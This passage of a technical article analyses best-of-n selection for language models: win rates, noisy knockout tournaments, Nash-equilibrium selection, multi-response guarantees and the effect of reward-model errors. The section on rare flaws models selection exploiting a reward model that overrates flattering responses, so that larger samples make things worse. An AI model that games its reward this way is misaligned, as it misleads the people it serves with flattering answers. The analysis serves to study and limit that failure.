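Paper and scissors have the same value, and w is 0.2 for the fourth response. All four rules return one of the three moves unless every candidate is the fourth response, which has probability 0.4ⁿ. Therefore

win rate = 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.4ⁿ.

The win rate is 62% for n = 2 and 68.7% for n = 4, and it never exceeds 70%. With many samples, the selector can almost always avoid the fourth response. But the opponent's response is rock, paper or scissors 60% of the time, and the selected move wins only half of those contests on average. If the judge ranked the three moves instead, the limit would be 90%. The other 10 points would be lost to ties between copies of the top response.

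Noise also limits the win rate. If the judge reverses a true ranking with probability e, the best possible response still loses a share e of its comparisons. With an error rate of 15%, the win rate cannot exceed 85%, even if the selector always finds that response.

### Knockout tournaments with noise

Suppose the judge has this 15% error rate and the selector always picks the best of four candidates. That candidate would beat a fresh draw 80% of the time under the true ranking. The judge reverses 15% of the results, so the measured win rate is 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 71%.

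A knockout with the same error rate sometimes eliminates the best candidate. Let F be the probability that a player in a given round comes from below a certain percentile. The winner of a match comes from below that percentile if both players do, or if only one does and wins by mistake. So for the next round,

F becomes F² + 2eF(1 − F).

Starting from F = u, where u is the percentile, and applying this formula once per round gives the distribution of the overall winner's percentile. With four candidates, the winner's true average percentile is 72.2%, compared with 80% without noise, and errors in the final judgement reduce the measured win rate to 65.5%.

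| n | No noise | Perfect selection, noisy judge | Noisy knockout, noisy judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 61.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 71.0% | 65.5% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 77.2% | 71.6% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 80.9% | 76.1% |
| Limit | 100% | 85% | 85% |

The noisy knockout reaches the same limit as perfect selection because the better response still has an advantage in every match, even with a 15% error rate. However, it needs more samples, with a knockout among 8 doing about as well as a perfect choice from 4.

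Deciding matches by a majority of several independent comparisons adds the fewest comparisons in the last rounds, which have the fewest matches. With four candidates, using a majority of three in the final adds two comparisons and raises the win rate from 65.5% to 67.4%. Doing this in both first-round matches instead adds four and raises it only to 67.2%. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) uses this idea in a tournament that repeats comparisons more often in later rounds. The number of comparisons this method needs to find a nearly best item with a given confidence is within a constant factor of the minimum possible.

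A developer can also use several judges. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a knockout tournament in which language-model verifiers, each responsible for one aspect of quality, vote on every match. However, majority votes can create cycles even if every verifier has a consistent ranking, as in Condorcet's paradox. If three candidates form such a cycle, the one that sits out the first match always wins.

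### Scaling laws for finding a correct answer

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, study knockouts for questions with right and wrong answers. They measure the chance that the selected answer is correct, not its win rate. Their language model gives a correct answer with probability p and prefers it to any wrong one with probability c > 1/2. If the number of candidates is a power of two, the share of correct answers grows from one round to the next at least as fast as

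p becomes p + (2c − 1)p(1 − p).

This is the formula for a noisy knockout again, with wrong answers in place of responses below a given percentile. With p = 0.3 and c = 0.85, the share of correct answers rises from 30% to 44.7%, 62.0%, 78.5% and 90.3% over four rounds, which takes 16 candidates and 15 comparisons. The final answer has a win rate of 80.2% against a single sample when the judge knows the right answer, compared with 84.8% for a perfect selector. The probability of failure falls as a power of n as n grows.

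If the model compares each pair K times and takes the majority, they prove that

probability of failure ≤ (1 − p)ⁿ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ · exp(−2K(c − 1/2)²).

The first term is the chance that no candidate is correct, and the second covers wrong decisions in the tournament. Both fall exponentially when n and K grow together. Increasing K alone leaves the first term unchanged.

These guarantees require correct answers to have an advantage over every wrong answer, so the assumption fails if even one persuasive wrong answer usually beats the correct ones. Chen and colleagues also analyse a league, in which each candidate meets K random opponents and the one with the highest share of wins is selected. The league can still work when some wrong answers usually beat correct ones, as long as the model sometimes gives a correct answer with a higher average win probability than every wrong one.

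Neither assumption implies the other, as the earlier table of a, b and c shows. A large knockout returns a, which beats both b and c, while a league ranks b first. The knockout is therefore right if only a is correct, and the league is right if only b is. The choice between the two methods depends on whether wrong answers are more likely to beat a correct one directly or to do unusually well on average.

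### An equilibrium over the candidates

An equilibrium mixture gives up some win rate against the base policy in return for protection against strong rivals. It also changes less abruptly than a reward-maximising policy when the population changes slightly. Munos and colleagues show this with their three groups of people, whose overall preferences are cyclic. If one group is slightly smaller than the others, a fitted reward scores one response slightly higher, and a policy that maximises the reward produces only that response. If the same group is slightly larger instead, the policy switches entirely to another response. The equilibrium mixture stays close to one third of each response in both cases.

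*Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, by Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, proposes two ways to apply the equilibrium rule to a model's samples. Best-of-Nash draws n responses, compares every pair with a trained preference model, and solves for the equilibrium exactly by linear programming. Nash Mirror Descent starts with equal probabilities, repeatedly shifts probability towards responses that do well against the current mixture, and averages the mixtures from all the steps. It is faster than Best-of-Nash for large n, but needs the same number of pairwise comparisons, which grows with the square of n.

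They measure success by the duality gap, which for this game equals 2v − 1, where v is the best win rate that any rival can achieve against the policy. A gap of 0 means that no rival wins more than half the time, and a gap of 0.1 means that none wins more than 55%. Their guarantees are

gap ≤ 3εC for Best-of-Nash, and gap ≤ 5εC for Nash Mirror Descent.

Here ε is the root-mean-square error of the preference model over random pairs of base-policy responses. C is the *coverage*, which equals one divided by the probability of the rarest response the base policy can produce. Both guarantees require n to be at least 4C·log(2/ε).

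For ten equally likely responses, C is 10. If ε is 0.01, Best-of-Nash needs 212 samples to guarantee that no rival wins more than 65% of the time, which is a weak guarantee for so many samples from a set of ten. C is never smaller than the number of possible responses, so for essays the theorem would require more samples than there are possible essays. The theorem applies to tasks with a short list of answers and cannot explain good results on open-ended prompts.

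The dependence on C is nevertheless unavoidable in the worst case. Hosseini and colleagues construct a preference model that gives one response a small edge over all the others and treats every other pair as evenly matched. They then consider two possibilities for the true preferences. In one, this response has a larger edge over a certain rival than the model predicts. In the other, the rival narrowly beats it. Both possibilities are equally far from the preference model, so no method can distinguish them, and every method has a gap of at least εC/(2√2) in one of the two. A large number of responses makes this worse because an error on that one pair hardly affects the average error ε.

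In an experiment judged by a language model, the base policy won 47.0% of the time against human-preferred responses. Best-of-Nash with 128 samples won 68.0%, 4 points more than selection with a Bradley–Terry reward. The comparison is fair because the reward model and the preference model had the same underlying network and training pairs. However, it doesn't separate the effect of using a model that sees both responses together from the effect of using a different selection rule.

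Another of their tests separates the two. With 64 samples and one preference model for both rules, they compared Best-of-Nash with selection by average win probability among the candidates:

| Prompts | Base policy | Highest average | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

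Most of the gain over the base policy therefore doesn't depend on the equilibrium rule. In 73.8% of the samples, the candidate with the highest average also beat every other candidate, so both rules returned the same response. The differences of 0.9 to 3.1 points between the rules are hard to distinguish from chance, because with 100 prompts per dataset the standard error of a single win rate can be as large as 5 points. The experiments also don't test the main advantage of an equilibrium, because they don't include a rival chosen to beat the selected response.

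### Learning from the winners of three

Laslier and Laslier prove that the equilibrium can also emerge without anyone solving for it. Each round of their urn process adds a ball of the winner's colour. If two random balls compete, the share of colours that the equilibrium never uses shrinks towards zero, but the remaining mixture may cycle forever. If a third random ball then challenges the winner, the mixture converges to the equilibrium with probability one. The result covers deterministic preferences, with or without cycles.

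Rock-paper-scissors shows why a third draw matters. In the earlier mixture of 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, choosing the winner of two draws multiplies these shares by 1, 1.25 and 0.75 respectively. Choosing the winner of three draws multiplies them by about 0.94, 1.44 and 0.69.

A single ball barely changes a large urn, so to first order, the product of the three shares grows if the multipliers add up to more than 3. With two draws, they add up to exactly 3 for any mixture of the three moves, so the product stays constant and the mixture circles the equilibrium. With three draws, they add up to 3.06 here, and to more than 3 whenever the shares are unequal, so the product grows until it reaches its maximum, where all three shares are equal.

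Convergence depends on the small steps, but a knockout replaces the whole mixture in every round. Starting from the same shares, one round of best-of-2 lowers the product from 0.0313 to 0.0293, and later rounds move the mixture further from the equilibrium. A developer who repeatedly trains a model to imitate its own best-of-2 faces the same problem if preferences are cyclic.

Random changes can keep such a process near the equilibrium. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes an urn in which balls occasionally change colour at random. In a simulation with 50,000 balls and ten million rounds, the mixture of colours approached the equilibrium and stayed near it most of the time, while its average over time converged to the equilibrium.

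## How does best-of-n fare against an opponent other than the base policy?

Published comparisons often use a fixed strong model as the opponent instead of the base policy. The win rate then depends on how the opponent's responses rank among those of the base policy.

### The opponent's percentile

Suppose again that the selector and the judge share a strict ranking and that the base policy never produces the same response twice. Let U be the percentile of the opponent's response, meaning the share of base-policy responses that it beats. Every response has a percentile, including those that a strong model might write but the base policy never would.

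One draw from the base policy loses to the opponent's response with probability U. Best-of-n loses only if all n draws do, which has probability Uⁿ. Therefore

win rate = 1 − E[Uⁿ],

where E is the average over the opponent's responses and, for a set of prompts, over the prompts as well. If the opponent is a fresh draw from the base policy, U is uniform and the formula gives n/(n+1). If it is best-of-m from the same base policy, the formula gives n/(n+m), as before.

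Against a single opponent response, the win rate of best-of-n equals pass@n, where a sample passes if it beats the opponent's response. An experimenter can therefore estimate it from one set of samples with the unbiased pass@n estimator. If the opponent's response beats 8 out of 10 base-policy responses, the estimated win rate of best-of-two is 37.8%.

### Why the opponent's strength does not settle the answer

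Often the only known fact about the opponent is q, the probability that it beats a single response from the base policy. This is the average of U, and it limits the win rate of best-of-n to a range:

1 − q ≤ win rate ≤ 1 − qⁿ.

The lower bound holds because U is between 0 and 1, so Uⁿ is at most U. The upper bound holds because uⁿ is convex in u, so the average of Uⁿ is at least the n-th power of the average of U. No one seems to have published these bounds for best-of-n, but both steps are standard.

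Best-of-n reaches the upper bound against an opponent whose responses are all at the same percentile. It falls to the lower bound if each of the opponent's responses is either better than everything the base policy can write or worse than all of it. For q = 0.8 and n = 8, the range is from 20% to 83.2%. Here are the win rates of best-of-n against three opponents that all beat a single response 80% of the time:

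| n | Always at the 80th percentile | Best-of-4 from the base policy | Unbeatable 60% of the time, otherwise at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 59.0% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| 8 | 83.2% | 66.7% | 39.8% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 94.1% | 40.0% |

The opponent in the last column could be a model that gets a crucial fact right on 60% of the prompts, where the base policy never does. No number of samples helps on those prompts, so best-of-n can't win more than 40% of the time. A developer who knows only that the opponent beats the base policy 80% of the time can't tell whether four samples will be enough to match it or whether no number will.

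The same problem affects real results. Against the human-preferred responses in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, a single sample won 47.0% of the time, so under the bounds the best of 128 could win between 47% and almost 100% of the time, even with a perfect selector and a noiseless judge. Its measured win rate was 64.0%, and the shortfall from 100% could come from the reward model, noise in the judgements or human responses that the base policy can't match.

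To get a stronger guarantee, we have to assume something about the top of the opponent's range. Sriraman and Block assume that the opponent is at most L times as likely as the base policy to produce any given response. They use this to limit the effect of selection errors, but it also gives a simple bound that is not in their paper. The average of Uⁿ over the opponent's responses is at most L times its average over base-policy responses, which is 1/(n+1), so

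loss rate ≤ L/(n+1).

When the opponent is best-of-4, L is 4, and the bound limits the loss rate of best-of-8 to 44.4%. The true loss rate is 33.3%. When L is 100, it takes 999 samples to guarantee a loss rate of at most 10%.

L is probably enormous when the opponent is a different model. If the opponent is twice as likely as the base policy to choose each of 100 successive words, the ratio for the whole text is 2¹⁰⁰. Sriraman and Block themselves criticise earlier work for a similar assumption about the policy a selector tries to match, because modern models write long responses. However, the bound also holds under a weaker condition, which ignores the wording and requires only that, for every fraction t, the opponent's response is in the top t of the base policy's range with probability at most Lt. The opponent in the last column of the table violates even this condition, because 60% of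 its responses are above the whole range.

The opponent can also affect how selection methods compare. If a user samples until a response passes a threshold, thresholds at the 75th and 80th percentiles have similar win rates against the base policy, 87.5% and 90%. Against an opponent that is always at the 80th percentile, they win 80% and 100% of the time. Sriraman and Block note this sensitivity for a selector that returns a random one of its top-scoring samples, since the opponent's responses may all be in a narrow band near the cutoff.

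### Policies can form a cycle under a strict ranking

A strict ranking of responses is transitive, but win rates between policies need not be. Munos and colleagues give an example based on a classic puzzle about dice. Nine responses are ranked from 1, the worst, to 9, the best, and each of three policies produces three of them equally often:

- X produces 2, 4 and 9.
- Y produces 1, 6 and 8.
- Z produces 3, 5 and 7.

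X beats Y in five of the nine possible pairings, because 9 beats all three of Y's responses while 2 and 4 each beat only the 1. Y beats Z and Z beats X at the same 5/9 rate, which completes a cycle. All three policies win exactly half the time against a random one of the nine responses, so comparing them against that common opponent would not reveal the cycle.

The cycle disappears if each side takes the best of two draws:

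| Comparison | One response each | Best of two each |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 55.6% | 60.5% |
| Y against Z | 55.6% | 70.4% |
| Z against X | 55.6% | 40.7% |

Selection favours X because X has the best response of all, and a second draw gives it another chance to produce that response. A developer choosing between X and Z as a base policy should therefore prefer Z for single responses and X for best-of-2. Comparing two models on single responses doesn't determine which is better with selection.

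Under a strict ranking, best-of-n policies from one base policy can't form a cycle, since the one with more samples always wins more than half the time. Extra samples also never lower the win rate against any other opponent, because Uⁿ never increases with n. The lower bound of 1 − q means that an opponent that usually loses to the base policy also usually loses to best-of-n. None of these results carries over to cyclic preferences. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, best-of-2 did worse than a single sample against a player who always chose scissors.

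### A guarantee against every opponent

For a given base policy, best-of-n has no guarantee against an arbitrary opponent, because the opponent may give responses that the base policy never produces. But a developer can choose the base policy. If everyone shares one strict ranking, the developer should choose a policy that always gives the best possible response, since no opponent can do better than tie with it.

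Cai and Zheng study the harder case in which users disagree. The same user picks a favourite from the model's k responses and compares it with the opponent's response. The opponent may know the base policy, but not which user will judge or which k responses the model will draw. If the opponent's response is also among the k, Cai and Zheng count this as a win for the model, because the user loses nothing by having the k responses instead.

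A base policy that guarantees a win rate of k/(k+1) against every opponent when it gives k responses must sometimes produce the favourite response of any large minority of users. With four responses, the guarantee is 80%. If more than 20% of users had the same favourite response and the model never produced it, an opponent that always gave that response would win more than 20% of the time, so the guarantee would fail.

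Choosing uniformly among all possible responses would also satisfy almost everyone, but only once k is comparable to the number of possible responses. The k/(k+1) guarantee doesn't depend on that number.

The proof uses a game with k+1 players. Each player chooses a policy and draws one response from it. A player's payoff is the probability that a random user strictly prefers that player's response to all the others.

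1. The rules treat all players alike, so by a standard theorem the game has a Nash equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy, π*.
2. At this equilibrium, all players have the same chance of winning. At most one of them can win, so each wins with probability at most 1/(k+1).
3. By the definition of an equilibrium, a player who switches to another policy while the others keep π* can't raise this probability.
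4. That player now has the role of the opponent, and the other k responses are independent draws from π*. The opponent therefore wins at most 1/(k+1) of the time, and the k draws win at least k/(k+1).

The second step is the familiar counting argument for a policy playing against itself, and it holds for any base policy. Only the extension to other opponents requires the equilibrium.

Earlier results on choosing committees in voting theory imply the same guarantee for a model that chooses its k responses jointly. Such a model is harder to train because the number of possible sets of responses grows exponentially with k. Cai and Zheng's version needs only independent draws from an ordinary model, which can generate them in parallel. They credit Charikar and colleagues with an independent proof of a similar result for users whose preferences are rankings.

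### Why no method does better in general

Cai and Zheng give two arguments that k/(k+1) is the best possible guarantee. The simpler one considers people who have no preferences and pick at random among the responses they see. They choose one of the model's k responses over the opponent's with probability k/(k+1), whatever the responses are.

The other argument applies to people with firm opinions. Suppose there are m possible responses and every ranking of them is equally common. The model shows at most k different responses at a time, so at least one of the m appears with probability at most k/m. Let the opponent always give that response. When it is missing from the model's set, it is the user's favourite among at most k+1 different responses with probability at least 1/(k+1). When it is present, the model wins. Together these give

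win rate ≤ k/(k+1) · (1 + 1/m).

For two responses out of 100 possible ones, the limit is 67.3%, and it approaches 2/3 as the number of possible responses grows. The argument also covers models that choose their k responses jointly.

These are worst cases. If users mostly agree, or if there are only a few possible responses, a model can guarantee much more.

### Repeated sampling from a two-player equilibrium

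For k = 1, the equilibrium is the two-player equilibrium that Munos and colleagues want a model to learn. No policy guarantees a higher win rate with a single response, but drawing more responses from the equilibrium policy may add almost nothing.

Suppose 51% of users prefer answer A and 49% prefer B. The two-player equilibrium always gives A because the majority prefers it, so every draw is A. Against an opponent that always answers B, the model therefore wins 51% of the time, regardless of the number of draws k.

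A model that gives A and B equally often does much better with two draws, because half the time it shows both answers and every user is satisfied. Against an opponent that always answers A, it loses only if both draws are B and the user prefers A, which has probability 1/4 × 0.51 = 12.75%. Against one that always answers B, it loses 12.25% of the time. It therefore wins at least 87% of the time against any opponent, and at least 96.8% with four draws.

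The equilibrium of the three-player game is almost the same mixture, with A 50.5% of the time, and it guarantees a win rate of 87.5%. In general, if a share s of users prefers A and the rest prefer B, the equilibrium odds of A to B are (s/(1 − s)) to the power 1/k. If two thirds of users prefer A and k = 2, the odds are 1.41 to 1, so the model answers B 41% of the time although only a third of users prefer it. The mixture is more even than the population because a second A is useless to someone who wants B. An equilibrium is not necessary to meet the guarantee of 2/3, since always answering A would also meet it here, but the equilibrium wins at least 88.6% of the time.

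The figure of 87% depends on counting an identical response as a win for the model. The table gives the lowest win rate against any opponent in the 51/49 example, for two draws:

| If the user's favourite appears on both sides | Always A | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Win for the model | 51% | 87.3% |
| User picks one of the copies at random | 51% | 66.2% |
| Half a win | 50% | 62.0% |

The even mixture does better under every rule, but its lead ranges from 12 to 36 points. The general guarantee also depends on the rule. If everyone prefers A, an opponent that always answers A can't lose to any response, so no model can guarantee more than 50% when a tie counts as half a win. The guarantee of k/(k+1) still holds if the user picks a copy at random, because k copies then have k chances out of k+1 of being picked. Cai and Zheng show that, under this rule, the best guarantee is exactly k/(k+1)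 for every population of rankings. In the example, the model reaches 2/3 by answering A about 53% of the time.

### How often does the equilibrium collapse?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a two-player equilibrium consists of a single response exactly when a majority prefers that response to each of the others. If people's rankings are independent and completely random, such a response becomes rare as the number of responses, n, grows. The probability that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n with three people and roughly as 1/n with any larger even number of people.

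Real rankings are less random, because people tend to agree that some answers are bad. In the earlier tests of Best-of-Nash, one of the 64 candidates usually beat all the others, so a single winner may be common in practice.

Even an equilibrium that mixes several responses can leave out the response that a minority prefers. Suppose we replace A in the example with three versions, A₁, A₂ and A₃, among which the population's preferences are cyclic. 51% of users prefer every version of A to B, and the other 49% prefer B to every version of A. No response now beats all the others, so the equilibrium is a mixture, but it contains only the three versions of A, in equal parts. Repeated sampling gives users a choice of versions but still wins only 51% of the time against B, because the samples never include the response that the other 49% want.

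A penalty for moving away from the base policy can prevent the collapse. Munos and colleagues study a version of their game with such a penalty, equal to τ times the KL divergence. In the 51/49 example, A's average win probability is 0.01 above B's against any mixture of the two. If the base policy gives both answers equally often, the equilibrium odds are therefore exp(0.01/τ) to 1 in favour of A. For τ = 0.01, the model answers A 73% of the time, and two draws win at least 73.8% of the time. For τ = 0.001, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 and the collapse is almost complete. The negative result about repeated sampling therefore applies to the exact equilibrium, but not necessarily to every model trained this way.

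Adding players doesn't help if the payoff stays the same. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025), each player maximises its average win rate against the others, again with a KL penalty. Without the penalty, if everyone else answers A, a player gets 50% by also answering A and 49% by answering B, so nobody switches. In Cai and Zheng's game, another A earns nothing because it can't strictly beat the copies already there, while B earns 49%, so the player has a reason to serve the minority who prefer B. Cai and Zheng acknowledge that training with the average payoff against a diverse set of opponents worked better in experiments than the two-player method.

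### Other numbers of responses

A developer has to choose k before training, but users may later ask for a different number of responses. Cai and Zheng prove that if a policy achieves the guarantee for k responses, then ℓ draws from it win at least min(k, ℓ)/(k+1) of the time. A model trained for four responses is therefore guaranteed a win rate of at least 80% with four or more, but only 40% with two and 20% with one. A model trained for two would be guaranteed at least 66.7% with two.

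The opponent may also show several responses. If it draws ℓ responses independently from one policy, a suitable base policy guarantees a win rate of k/(k+ℓ). This matches the formula for best-of-n against best-of-m and is again the best possible guarantee in general. An opponent that chooses its ℓ responses jointly can avoid duplicates and cover more tastes. The equilibrium policy of the (k+1)-player game guarantees (k+1−ℓ)/(k+1) against it. With four responses on each side, this guarantee is 20%, compared with 50% against independent draws. The best possible guarantee against a joint choice is unknown for ℓ above 1, but it can't exceed k/(k+ℓ).

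Cai and Zheng propose a way to train the model for a contest between independent draws. They reward a response according to how often it wins together with k−1 other samples from the current model, against ℓ more samples. A response that repeats what the others offer therefore earns less than one that satisfies a different group. In theory, a suitable algorithm converges to an optimal policy, but the proof gives no rate of convergence. They have not yet tested the method on a language model.

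## How much of the win rate survives when the selector is wrong?

In practice, a learned reward model usually selects the response, and people or another model judge it. The earlier calculations with noisy comparisons assumed random errors, but a reward model's errors are systematic. A model that overrates flattery does so in every round, and drawing more samples gives it more flattering responses to choose from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of training on human preferences, warns that a larger n may make it easier to find responses that exploit such errors.

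### A guarantee from the pairwise error

Suppose the selector and the judge each have a strict ranking, and the base policy never repeats a response. The *pairwise error*, d, is the probability that the two rankings put two random base-policy responses to the same prompt in opposite orders.

By the selector's ranking, the selected response beats a fresh draw with probability n/(n+1). The judge's verdict differs only if the two rankings disagree about that pair. For two ordinary draws, this happens with probability d. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as before, so for the selected response and a fresh draw it happens with probability at most n·d. Therefore

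win rate ≥ n/(n+1) − n·d.

Sriraman and Block prove a more general lemma that covers any policy, with an extra term for responses whose probability rises by more than a chosen factor.

The bound is highest near n = 1/√d − 1, where it equals (1 − √d)². For d = 0.01, this gives n = 9 and a guaranteed win rate of 81%. For d = 0.25, the best guarantee is 25%, which is useless because a single sample already wins half the time.

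The possible loss is in fact only half as large, a refinement that is not in their paper. Take two responses that the rankings order differently. If best-of-n returns the selector's favourite and the opponent is the other response, the judge turns a win into a loss. If the roles are reversed, the judge turns a loss into a win, which partly compensates. Let u and v be the selector's percentiles for two random responses. Then

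shortfall from n/(n+1) = ½ · average of |n·uⁿ⁻¹ − n·vⁿ⁻¹|, counting 0 for pairs on which the rankings agree.

The difference inside the average is never more than n, so the shortfall is at most n·d/2. For d = 0.01, the guaranteed win rate at n = 9 rises to 85.5%, and the highest guaranteed win rate is 86.4%, at n = 13.

Even this bound guarantees an improvement over a single sample only if d is below 1/6, which is a demanding condition when people are the judges. If all pairs were equally hard, even a perfect selector would disagree with a single labeller on about 17% of pairs at the agreement rate of Stiennon and colleagues' labellers.

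The error rate must also be measured by comparing responses to the same prompt. Landesberg points out that scores can correlate well with quality across a dataset just because they are higher on easy prompts. In one illustration, the best of four responses has a quality of 0.90, but the scoring model gives all four the same top score, so the quality of its selections averages only 0.74, no better than picking at random.

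### How a rare flaw can ruin a large sample

Suppose a share s of the base policy's responses flatter the reader. The selector ranks these above all other responses, and the judge ranks them below. The two rankings otherwise agree, so they differ only on pairs with exactly one flattering response, which gives d = 2s(1 − s).

When best-of-n returns a flattering response, the judge's percentile for it is lower than the selector's by 1 − s. For any other response, it is higher by s. The sample contains no flattery with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, so

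win rate = n/(n+1) − (1 − s) + (1 − s)ⁿ.

If one response in 200 is flattering, the selector and the judge agree on 99% of pairs. The win rate rises to 87.1% at n = 14, then falls to 71.5% at n = 64 and 8% at n = 512, because 92% of samples of 512 responses include a flattering one. At n = 9 the win rate is 86.1%, so the guarantee of 85.5% is nearly the best possible.

### When errors do little harm

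Suppose the selector's score and the true quality of a response are jointly normal with correlation ρ = 0.7. They rank a random pair of responses the same way with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, or 74.7%, so the disagreement probability d is about 0.25 and the worst-case bound guarantees nothing.

The actual win rate is much better. Let M be the highest of n independent standard normal scores. The selected response has quality ρM plus independent normal noise with variance 1 − ρ², and the opponent's quality is standard normal. The difference between them therefore has mean ρM and variance 2 − ρ², which gives

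win rate = average of Φ(ρM/√(2 − ρ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Numerical integration gives the third column of this table. The last two columns use the flattery formula, once with a pairwise error of 1% and once with the same 25% error as the normal example.

| n | Perfect selector | Correlation 0.7, d = 25% | Flattery in 0.5% of responses, d = 1% | Flattery in 15% of responses, d = 25% |
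|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 61.4% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 70.6% | 78.5% | 47.4% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 77.8% | 85.5% | 31.3% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 83.2% | 86.9% | 16.6% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 90.2% | 71.5% | 13.3% |

When the selector's errors are normally distributed, its win rate keeps rising towards 100%, but slowly. It takes 11 samples to reach 80%, which a perfect selector reaches with four. At n = 64, it does much better than the selector that agrees with the judge on 99% of pairs.

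The reason is where the errors occur. Let g(u) be the average judge's percentile of responses at the selector's percentile u. The winner's percentile under the selector has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so

win rate = ∫₀¹ g(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

If g increases everywhere, a larger n always raises the win rate, because it shifts the winner towards higher values of u. This happens in the normal example, where a higher score always means higher quality on average. In the flattery examples, g drops sharply near the top of the range. As n grows, the win rate approaches the value of g at the top, but the pairwise error averages over the whole range. A test on random pairs can therefore miss the errors that matter most for a large n.

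### What a well-chosen n can guarantee

Sriraman and Block compare best-of-n with a target policy, which can be any policy whose responses the base policy can also give. The *regret* is the target's win rate against the base policy minus best-of-n's win rate against it. It depends on the pairwise error and on how hard the target is to reach by sampling.

For the second quantity they use E_M, the part of the target's probability that exceeds M times the base policy's. Suppose the target returns a random response from the best tenth of the base policy's output, which makes each of those responses ten times as likely. E_M is then zero for M = 10, but for M = 4 it is 0.1 × (10 − 4) = 0.6. Up to a constant factor, their upper bound is

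regret ≤ n·d·log(1/d) + E_M, with M = n/log(1/d).

The first term grows with n because the selector's errors matter more in a larger sample. The second term shrinks because more samples make the target easier to attain.

The proof first caps the target at M times the base policy's probabilities, which lowers the win rate by at most E_M. Rejection sampling, which accepts or rejects draws at random, can imitate the capped target with n draws unless it rejects them all, which happens with probability about e^(−n/M). Best-of-n does at least as well by the selector's scores as any other choice from the same draws. Finally, replacing the selector's ranking with the judge's adds an error of at most M·d for the capped target and n·d for best-of-n.

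The matching lower bound applies to every method that can only draw samples and score them. For each such method there are rankings with pairwise error at most d, and a target, for which the regret is at least a constant times the smallest possible value of M·d + E_M. The proof uses a set of responses that has probability at most d under the base policy and that the method returns with probability at most 2d. The target concentrates on these responses, and the judge gives them a bonus that the method can't detect because the selector's scores don't include it.

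Best-of-n has nearly the best worst-case guarantee, but only if the developer chooses n well. If the opponent is a different policy that is at most L times as likely as the base policy to give any response, the error term in the upper bound is L times as large.

### Limiting the harm at large n

To remove the dependence on a good choice of n, Sriraman and Block propose a variant that maximises the selector's average score minus a penalty proportional to E_M. The solution is simple. The user draws n responses and returns a random one from the top n/M of them, rounded up. For large n, this is the threshold method described earlier, with an acceptance rate of 1/M. Up to a constant factor,

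regret ≤ E_M + M·d + 1/n.

The error term now contains M instead of n, so extra samples no longer increase the influence of the selector's errors.

With M = 10 and flattery in 0.5% of responses, the variant's win rate approaches 90.5% as n grows. Flattering responses make up a twentieth of the selector's top tenth, and increasing n can't raise that share. Ordinary best-of-n peaks at 87.1% and then collapses. In the normal example, however, the variant levels off at 83.5%, while best-of-64 wins 90.2%. The variant's protection therefore lowers the win rate when the selector's top scores are trustworthy. The developer must also choose M. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain dominant wherever users don't need performance to hold up at large n.

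Another option is soft best-of-n, which returns each candidate with probability proportional to exp(β × score). A small β makes the choice nearly random, and a very large β gives ordinary best-of-n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, find in theory and experiments that soft best-of-n reduces the damage from reward model errors, especially when the model is poor. They measure average true reward, so their results do not directly give win rates. Developers could also combine several reward models, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) considers this impractical because organisations typically train only one per domain. It proposes a pessimistic form of best-of-n that needs only one unmodified reward model.

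### Why average reward leads to a different verdict

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n is suboptimal. The two papers disagree because they measure different things and make different assumptions about the reward model.

Huang and colleagues measure the average true reward and assume that the reward model has a small root-mean-square error, ε, on base-policy responses. That assumption still allows very large errors on rare responses. If a reward model is exact except for an error of 10 points on one response in a thousand, its mean squared error is only 0.1, but a sample of 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of including at least one with that error. In general, an error confined to one response in n can be as large as ε√n, and n samples will often include such a response. In the worst case they construct, best-of-n loses at least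 about 0.17·ε·√n of average reward relative to the target.

Rarer responses can have larger errors, so a method can gain by discounting them. Huang and colleagues do this with a penalty based on the χ²-divergence, another measure of distance from the base policy, and their method achieves the best possible guarantee for average reward. With win rates, an overrated response can lose at most one comparison, however large the error in its score, so the reason for the extra discount disappears. Sriraman and Block construct cases where the χ² method's regret, even with the best possible setting, is any chosen multiple of their own variant's regret.

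A small pairwise error in the reward model does not imply a small squared error, or vice versa. Doubling every score leaves the pairwise error at zero but can make the squared error very large. Now suppose that 10% of responses are excellent and the rest are almost equally good. Tiny scoring errors can scramble the order of the other 90%, which produces a pairwise error of about 20% with almost no squared error. This lowers the win rate but barely changes the average reward.

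Sriraman and Block doubt that the size of a reward has a clear meaning. They also point out that well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the χ² method in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, either in performance or in the number of samples it needed. But for a medical assistant, one dangerous answer may outweigh many small improvements, and a win rate counts that answer as a single loss. Average reward is the better measure there if the developer can put a credible number on the harm.

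Although the two papers reach different conclusions, both find that a large n can be harmful and that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal when answers are either right or wrong.

### Measured win rates

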